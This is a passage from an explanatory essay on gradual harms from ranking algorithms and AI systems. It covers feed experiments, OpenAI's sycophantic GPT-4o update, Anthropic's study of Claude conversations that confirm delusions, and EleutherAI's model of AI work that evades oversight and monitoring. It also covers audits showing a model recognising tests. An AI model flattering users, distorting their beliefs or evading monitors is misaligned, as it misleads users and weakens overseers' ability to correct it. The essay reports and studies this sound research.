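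Studies have found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme political videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these videos step by step. An automated account that always clicks the top recommendation can show that this is possible, but researchers need other methods to find out how many people reach the videos this way.

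### Do people want what they get?

Milli and colleagues used donated data to test whether Twitter's ranking served its users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that each of 806 American users would see in the algorithmic feed, and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

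The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side. Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18.

Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site, which was the proxy. Average satisfaction also rose a little, but satisfaction with political posts fell. A company that tracked only the two averages would have seen no problem. The researchers found the drop because they surveyed people about individual posts and analyzed the political ones separately.

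To look for the cause, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds for the same values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that didn't. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that conflicted with their values. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but that the ranking algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them.

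This fits the weight the code gives to replies. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The mismatch was also larger for Democrats, and Epstein doesn't know whether they argue more or whether X has more right-wing posts for them to argue with. He told Stanford HAI, in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Christiano expected proxies to prevail for the same reason.

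One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want, which Milli and colleagues simulated by choosing the ten posts each user had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. They contained about as much hostility towards the user's opponents as before. What people say they want is also a proxy, and it can leave out their interest in getting along with people they disagree with.

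The ratings had only three levels, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without political hostility, the new feeds contained much less of it and didn't become more one-sided. But this required someone to judge that hostility was bad, and that judgment couldn't be derived from users' clicks or ratings. Users could make more of these choices themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set how much each value should count in their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds reflected the values they chose. This shows that the controls work, but not that using them makes people better off.

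### Do feeds change what people believe?

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the study detected no significant change in their political attitudes, including affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party).

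The study's data came from September to December 2020, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, and this timing later caused a dispute. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the study hadn't accounted for these emergency changes. Readers might conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when it may have done so only because of the changes.

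The criticism applies most strongly to the findings about what people saw. It also makes the result about attitudes harder to interpret, because people who kept the algorithm had a cleaner feed than usual for part of the study. In an ordinary month, the difference in attitudes between the groups might have been larger, or there might still have been none.

Gauthier and colleagues found another possible reason for the lack of an effect. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

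Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

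The researchers think the difference comes from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people started following them. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps following the accounts it led them to, so an experiment that only turns it off would miss this effect.

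Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. Sample size doesn't explain the difference in results, since about 3,760 people started with the algorithm on and only about 1,200 with it off.

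If the researchers are right, removing a bad proxy won't necessarily undo its effects. People would have to find out early which accounts or habits the algorithm was encouraging, because after it had run for years, a comparison with and without the algorithm might show no difference.

Researchers can also keep the algorithm and change users' exposure to one kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this without X's involvement, using a browser extension and 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some users and showed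 other users extra posts of this kind.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than users whose feeds hadn't changed, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of growing dislike between American parties. Both estimates are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

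Piccardi and colleagues found that showing users fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that a platform could do this at little cost to its business. The evidence that the cost would be small is weaker. Users who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but if they are real, likes fell by 16% and reposts by 38%. A company that depends on engagement would want a much larger test before deciding whether to make the change.

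### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether feeds affect politics, but they made different changes for different people.

| Experiment | Who took part | What changed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, late 2020 | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X users with the algorithm on, 2023 | Algorithm off | None detected |
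| Gauthier and colleagues | X users with the algorithm off, 2023 | Algorithm on | More conservative views on current issues, but no change in feelings about parties |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X users with political feeds, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Warmer or colder feelings about the other party's supporters |

People respond differently to the same posts. On X, the change in views came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Piccardi's study included only people whose feeds had at least 5% political posts, so its results might not apply to someone who uses X to follow football.

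The period of a study matters because platforms, owners and news all change. Gauthier's experiment took place after Musk bought Twitter but a year before he endorsed Trump. Researchers also can't always tell when a platform changes its algorithm during a study.

A recommender system can only rank the posts available. Milli's simulated feeds drew on about twenty posts per user, and half of those came from the engagement-based ranking. If the pool had included more polite posts from the other side, people might have chosen them. In a different country, or with different creators, the same code and weights could produce a much calmer feed.

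### What creators produce

All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so the supply of posts stayed the same. But creators learn which posts the ranking promotes, and if angry posts reach more people, creators have a reason to write more of them.

On a hypothetical platform, hostile posts would make up 10% of everything published if no feed rewarded them. The ranking encourages creators to write more of them, which raises the share to 20%. It also favours hostile posts when it fills each feed, so they make up 30% of what a typical user sees. If researchers give one user a chronological feed, the share she sees falls to 20%. If the platform turned off the ranking for everybody and creators went back to their old habits, it would fall to 10%. Even a perfectly run experiment on one user would therefore detect only half of the ranking's effect.

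This is a practical example of a structural explanation. Neither the ranking model nor any one user's feed contains the 10% that people would publish without the ranking. Milli and colleagues list this as a limit of their study. They also note that the algorithm may influence whom people follow, and Gauthier's team later found that it does.

Some researchers have tried to study the whole system by simulating it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow each other. No algorithm predicted what each user would react to, but familiar problems still appeared. Users mostly followed people who shared their politics, a small number of accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan voices had more influence.

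The researchers then tried six remedies, and none worked well. For example, a chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices stand out more. The researchers suspect the problems come from a loop in which people repost what provokes them, and those reposts bring new followers to whoever wrote the original post. If so, the cause would lie outside any ranking model, and inspecting or fixing one wouldn't be enough.

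The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. Posts with many reposts had a better chance of reaching strangers, so the platform did rank posts by popularity in a simple way. The language models had also learned from online text, including a great deal about how partisans behave on social media, so they may have reproduced those descriptions instead of showing what people would do on a new platform.

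Comparing simulations with real people helps. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), written partly by researchers at Meta, describes a simulation of three ways to get 13,835 agents to engage with verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best. The researchers had a comparable study of people for one method, adding more news, and its results pointed in the same direction. This is encouraging for short-term reactions such as likes, but it doesn't show whether simulated creators change what they make over several years as real ones would.

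### What European law has added

The EU's Digital Services Act could give researchers better data. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their recommender systems, pay for an independent audit every year, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request internal data to study these risks.

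The audits check whether a company has met its legal duties. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment and offers a feed without profiling. The platform can pass even if no one has measured how its usual feed affects people's beliefs.

Regulators have used the law to demand access to data and preserve evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. A month later it extended an order requiring X to keep documents about its algorithms until the end of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*.

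The law has had less influence on what we know about effects, because none of the experiments above depended on it. Meta cooperated with one voluntarily, and in the others the researchers recruited users themselves. All of the experiments studied Americans, so they provide little evidence about countries with more parties or less hostility between them.

Internal data could help most in studying what creators produce. Suppose X had given friends' replies their extra weight in Germany three months before France. Researchers could compare what popular accounts in the two countries published during those months. If hostile posts fell from 10% to 7% of everything published in Germany and stayed at 10% in France, the change in ranking would be a likely cause. Only the company has all the data researchers would need: the dates of each change, the countries affected, and a sample of all posts, including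 those the ranking showed to almost nobody.

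## Whether companies act on what they learn about their models

A company that runs a feed or a chatbot already has the internal data that outside researchers ask for, and a harm can continue long after its staff have found it. Wells Fargo's executives had a better metric and kept it to themselves. Better tools for finding problems could prevent many slow failures if most happen because nobody noticed, but they won't prevent many if companies usually know about the problem and don't act.

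For a signal inside a model to lead to a correction, someone has to detect it, and someone has to understand it well enough to know what to change. The finding then has to reach a person with the authority to act. Finally, the company has to bear the cost, perhaps while its rivals carry on as before. If each step has some chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of a correction is the product of all four. With invented numbers:

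| Situation | Detect | Understand | Have authority | Bear the cost | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Perfect interpretability | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% |
| A law makes rivals bear the same cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 63% |

Even perfect tools leave the chance that a company acts at about one in five here. They raise that chance by 44 percentage points when a law deals with the cost of acting, but by only 15 when nothing does, so the tools and the law work much better together.

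In practice, the steps also affect one another. Strong evidence makes a costly decision easier to defend, and a company that doesn't want to pay for a fix may avoid looking for the problem. A slow failure gives people more than one chance to correct it. A company with an independent 6.3% chance of correcting the problem at each of twenty releases would have a 73% chance of correcting it at some point. But if the same executive rejects the fix for the same reason each time, the later chances add almost nothing.

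### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

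A small shift in weight can be enough. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins:

candid: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64

If the ratings count for 30%, the totals are 0.64 and 0.66, and training starts to favour flattery.

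Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

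The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could tell something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

An internal measure might have changed the decision to launch. Persona vectors, which researchers introduced later that year, could have measured how far the new version had moved towards sycophancy, giving the testers numerical evidence for their unease. But a set of questions that tempt a model to flatter could also have provided such evidence, and after the rollback OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. With either measure, managers who knew that users liked the new version might have interpreted a higher sycophancy score as welcome warmth. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user tests look good, addresses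 that risk more directly.

This failure was also easy to correct because the change was large enough to notice within days and OpenAI still had the earlier version. If flattery had instead increased slightly with each release, no single update would have looked alarming, and nobody would have known which version to restore.

### What Facebook's staff knew

Facebook staff raised warnings for years. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family to improve users' well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason in internal documents, which showed that people had been commenting and sharing less and that the company feared they might eventually leave.

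Facebook measured its success with points. A like earned one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how close the people were. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people who were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was significant and no share had text, the post earned

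16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points

before multipliers, as many as 545,000 likes.

BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that its new feed ranking rewarded divisive posts. He had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. When they surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had, by its own estimate, increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Experiments on individual users' feeds would have missed this change, but Facebook learned of it by talking to the parties, without reading a model's activations.

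Staff also had a remedy. The ranking favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to repair, so this condition judged the repair by its effect on the same proxy.

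In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its executives told Hagey and Horwitz that any ranking system risks promoting harmful content and that partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the claim that the ranking causes polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why a change that had helped with health information could not be extended if it reduced engagement.

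At first Facebook did lack knowledge. A former employee said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. Interpretability might have helped then, although the change's effect depended on how publishers and political parties would respond. By 2019 the staff understood a good deal, and by 2020 the main obstacle was what Facebook would have to give up.

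### Why users can approve of what weakens them

OpenAI responded to its sycophancy problem partly by promising to give long-term satisfaction more weight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, and two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

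They looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own life, and rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
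|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% for software. At the rate found for severe cases, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it might seriously distort someone's beliefs.

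These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as agreeing with both "none" and "moderate". The ratings also measure only the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in about 1 in 5,600. Both rates are probably underestimates, because people rarely return to a chat to report what happened.

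Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so less often than average when they had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

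Timing explains the first part of this. Suppose 1,000 people want to send an angry message to a partner, and the chatbot writes it for them. At the time, 800 approve, but 300 of those later regret sending it. With another 1,000 people, the chatbot first asks what they hope will happen. Only 650 approve, and 50 of those later have regrets. A company that trains on immediate ratings would favour writing the message, by 800 to 650. If it collected ratings again a week later, asking first would win by 600 to 500.

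Waiting wouldn't help a company find the harm from false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them may still be grateful a year later to the chatbot that agreed. To find this harm, a company has to compare what users believe with the facts.

Approval doesn't directly determine how a model behaves, however. Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use it to reward the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, then used a preference model to choose among them. This didn't change the share of harmful answers much, so the preference model neither pushed Claude towards weakening its users nor reliably stopped it from doing so.

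The problem may also be growing. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

All of these findings came from reading text. A probe could help separate flattery from honest mistakes by showing whether Claude represented a belief as false while confirming it. But many of the users had asked for a verdict or a script and then accepted it with little resistance, so Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient". It also suggests better user education and safeguards that follow a user's pattern over time.

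### When companies have accepted a cost

The most prominent recent example of a company slowing itself down is Anthropic. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

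*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution. They might react differently to a permanent loss of users' attention, which is what Facebook feared.

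The delay is weaker evidence on whether companies act on findings, because Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. It does show that a company can take the last step in the chain, which is to hold back even though its rivals haven't agreed to do the same. OpenAI's rollback and Facebook's change for health information are better examples of findings that led to action, though in both cases the company could act without giving up much.

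Amodei thinks competition can sometimes favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This could work for practices that recruits can see and admire, but it seems less likely to work for a bank's decision to sell fewer accounts. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would spread the burden across rivals, as in the third row of the table above.

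### How observation and correction depend on each other

The research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of what it calls AI governability. The model covers AI systems that help to build the next generation of AI. Some of their work is "uncooperative", meaning that it tends to make later systems harder to oversee and correct. Developers have documented some kinds of misbehaviour without fixing them (b), have fixed others (s), and miss the rest (e). Two shares follow:

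share observed = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

share fixed = s / (b + s + e)

Only the second share limits uncooperative work. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, that work grows from 5% of the total to about 25%. To keep it below 10%, developers would need to monitor roughly three times as much or fix known problems about six times as fast.

A rough calculation from the model's equations shows why these two remedies have similar effects. Developers fix documented problems at a rate ρ, while growth in AI work keeps diluting everything they have documented or fixed. When these processes balance, s = ρb, so developers have fixed a share ρ / (1 + ρ) of what they know about. EleutherAI sets ρ at 1.27, which gives 56%. Suppose monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour at the start, and evasion stays the same:

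| Policy | Share observed | Share of known problems fixed | Share of all misbehaviour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Three times the monitoring | 75% | 56% | 42% |
| Fixing six times as fast | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| Fixing every known problem at once | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| More monitoring, but no fixing | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Developers can only fix problems they can observe, which limits how much faster fixing helps. In EleutherAI's full model, about 8% of the work remains uncooperative even when fixing is extremely fast. The last row represents a company that keeps studying a problem and never acts.

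EleutherAI treats the rate at which problems get fixed as a constant and leaves out policy responses, so its model can show how much a company's willingness to act matters but can't predict how willing a company will be. Several of the model's other numbers rest on weak evidence, and EleutherAI did not set out to model gradual disempowerment. In a slow failure, the company might not list the behaviour as a problem to fix.

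In the model's simulations, every future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, though their rates of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of each other. A sensible manager who saw a low, steady rate might therefore have an honest reason to wait.

### A record of findings and responses

The public evidence is skewed in both directions. Companies announce the occasions when they acted, while leaks and lawsuits reveal the occasions when they didn't. Nobody can work out from either how often a finding leads to a correction. For that, companies would have to record each finding when staff make it, before anyone knows what the response will be. An entry would include:

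- the date, and whether the evidence came from activations, behavioural tests, complaints or surveys;
- who learned of the finding, and which of them could act on it;
- the expected cost of a correction, and whether rivals faced the same cost;
- the decision and the reasons for it, including any decision to do nothing;
- an outside check, some months later, of whether the harm had fallen.

The record would also need to include harms that staff missed. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, along with the tests and working conditions of their time, so that auditors can apply newer tests to them later. It found from Anthropic's published reports that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same model. Investigators could then take, say, 100 harms discovered over five years and search the company's files for earlier warnings. If staff had clear evidence of 70 of them beforehand, the main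 problem would be a lack of will or power to act, whereas if they had evidence of only ten, it would be a lack of knowledge.

To test whether interpretability makes action more likely, a company could prepare evidence from inside the model for every finding and show it to the people deciding in a random half of cases. Comparing findings that happen to have such evidence with those that don't wouldn't be enough, since teams may look inside a model only when a problem already seems serious. If the deciders approved corrections in 50% of the cases where they saw the evidence and 30% of the others, the evidence would be changing decisions as well as informing people. The company should analyze cheap and expensive corrections separately, because the evidence might make no difference to whether the expensive ones are approved.

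Companies could also agree on their responses in advance, which would make it easier to see when they fail to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes this, with warning levels from 0 to 5 and seven indicators, one of which is gradual drift. The levels rise mainly with the number and severity of incidents, but a slow failure may not produce any incident that people recognise. Some of the triggers should therefore be measurements, such as a ten-point rise in sales offers since the first version.

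A company has a reason to leave embarrassing findings out of the record, so someone else should keep it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at other companies. They would be well placed to keep the record, provided they could publish how many findings had led to no action.

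## Whether research funding neglects gradual risks

Critics of interpretability complain that it attracts people and money that could do more good elsewhere. For slow failures, the obvious alternative is systemic research, which studies harm that arises from interactions between models, companies and institutions. The complaint then combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: interpretability gets much more money and many more people than systemic research, this is a mistake, and moving resources to systemic research would help.

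Funding for interpretability and funding for gradual loss of control are awkward to compare, because interpretability is a method and gradual loss of control is a problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment* under interpretability, but puts *Gradual Disempowerment* itself under a heading about whose values AI should follow.

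### Who works on what

Arb Research estimated how many full-time staff each line of technical safety research has. Its estimates for fourteen kinds of research on models' internals, or interpretability, total 384 to 934 people. The six kinds it groups under "Multi-agent first", which cover groups of AI systems and their place in society, total 40 to 65. By these estimates, interpretability has about 6 to 23 times as many people.

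The totals are rough, since Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and probably counted some people more than once. They also leave out policy, strategy, resilience and what Arb calls indirect risk, the areas where much of the work on slow failures would be.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff by organisation instead. The ten interpretability organisations it lists have 122 people, 40 of them at Anthropic. Two groups working on multi-agent alignment and one working on lock-in, the risk that bad arrangements become permanent, have 13 people in total. But the analysis also counts 489 people at organisations that work on AI policy, governance and advocacy. If a quarter of those people worked on gradual risks, there would be about as many of them as there are people at the interpretability organisations. The analysis doesn't give the actual fraction.

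It also puts all of Google DeepMind, including its interpretability team, under a general heading, and it leaves out people who don't call their work AI safety. One reader commented that social scientists have produced a "gigantic literature" on AI governance. The economists who studied German petrol prices wouldn't appear in either count. So the claim about talent is probably right for technical research at self-described AI safety organisations, but it could easily be wrong if you include everyone who studies what algorithms do to markets, media and government.

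### Where the money goes

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, lists $763.6 million in grants between 2005 and mid-2026, of which only $1.04 million went to interpretability. The list is too incomplete for this to refute the complaint. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. The history's largest category, field-building ($326.1 million), includes fellowships, and some of the people it supports probably work on interpretability.

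Companies also pay for their own teams. If each of the 40 people counted at Anthropic cost a hypothetical $500,000 a year, the company would spend $20 million a year on them, about twenty times the listed grants for all interpretability research.

Other published funding figures come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, Cummings's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (2026), the directory *Funding* (2026) and the grants website Manifund.

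| Source of money | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Donors in the funder bulletin | About $550 million in 2025, with about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Any split by topic, and some money appears twice |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation in the same list | $30 million in 2025, with $100 million expected in 2026 | The share for cooperation between AI systems, one of its several aims |
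| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI | What the funded organisations study |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK government | £27 million for 60 projects | The split between topics |
| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million | Other uses of interpretability, since the pilot is about deception |
| Investors in Goodfire, an interpretability company | $50 million | The cost of teams inside larger companies |
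| A grant through Manifund | $85,000 | Research, since it paid for a feature film about gradual disempowerment |

These figures can't show whether interpretability gets more money. Where the purpose is clear, funding does tend to go towards sudden dangers. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and *A genealogy of AI safety* describes this as a real shift in its agenda towards cyberattacks by autonomous systems. The paper also lists five private investments in safety start-ups, totalling $268.5 million. All of that went to AI security companies except Goodfire's $50 million.

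If any topic is crowding systemic research out of the journals, published papers suggest that it may be attacks on models and defences against them, rather than the interpretability work that critics blame. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, though the shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. Over the same period, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%, leaving about 7% for everything else in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* used a narrower definition and found that interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while safety papers as a whole grew slightly faster, from 351 to 3,813.

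These counts depend on what people call safety. *Whose Safety?* classifies work on accountability as ethics, which excludes much of the research on institutions from its safety papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has separate categories for multi-agent safety, governance and the effects of products on society, such as addictiveness. A paper on gradual loss of control could be placed in any of them.

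### Would other methods do the job better?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is the best-known argument that the field overvalues interpretability. It reviews the claimed benefits and argues that for nearly every one, some other method would probably work better. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, Segerie would expect it to have done this by prompting the model. He also doubts that researchers could make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

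Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that many stories of catastrophe involve no deception, including Christiano's "You get what you measure" and Critch's production web. He added that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though people fully understand how they work. He thought enough coordination between people would prevent disaster, but no amount of interpretability would be enough by itself. Yet 14 of the 16 projects at the end of a training course for new researchers in June 2023 were about interpretability.

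Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He compared the demand for a list of benefits to asking what electricity was for before anyone knew how it worked. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind expected the field to provide new tools whose uses are hard to predict. After an alarming incident, for example, researchers might use it to tell whether a model had deceived people, exploited a badly specified goal or lacked information.

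In his reply, Greenblatt separated two kinds of interpretability. Working out a model's algorithm from its smallest parts would have to succeed almost completely to be useful, and he estimated that an explanation of a model with a trillion weights would fill at least 200,000 pages. He saw a clearer use for simpler methods that start from a high-level question, such as probes. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob argued that such a full explanation is unnecessary. Deception is a high-level behaviour, he reasoned, and if only a few such behaviours are active at each word, checking every word for it might take little computation. He called this a plausible story rather than a prediction, and said it didn't make interpretability more important than coordination or politics.

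When Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his post, he thought he had been too pessimistic about what was feasible and largely wrong to think that publishing interpretability research was dangerous. But he still couldn't name a reverse-engineering technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task. Potts (2025) defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but conceded that safety had improved mostly through behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. His example was the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI fixed, as far as the public knows, without examining its activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

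The record has improved since then. Google now uses probes to catch misuse of Gemini. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns activations into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model thought it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. A behavioural test would have difficulty finding this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. However, neither the probes nor the audit dealt with a slow failure.

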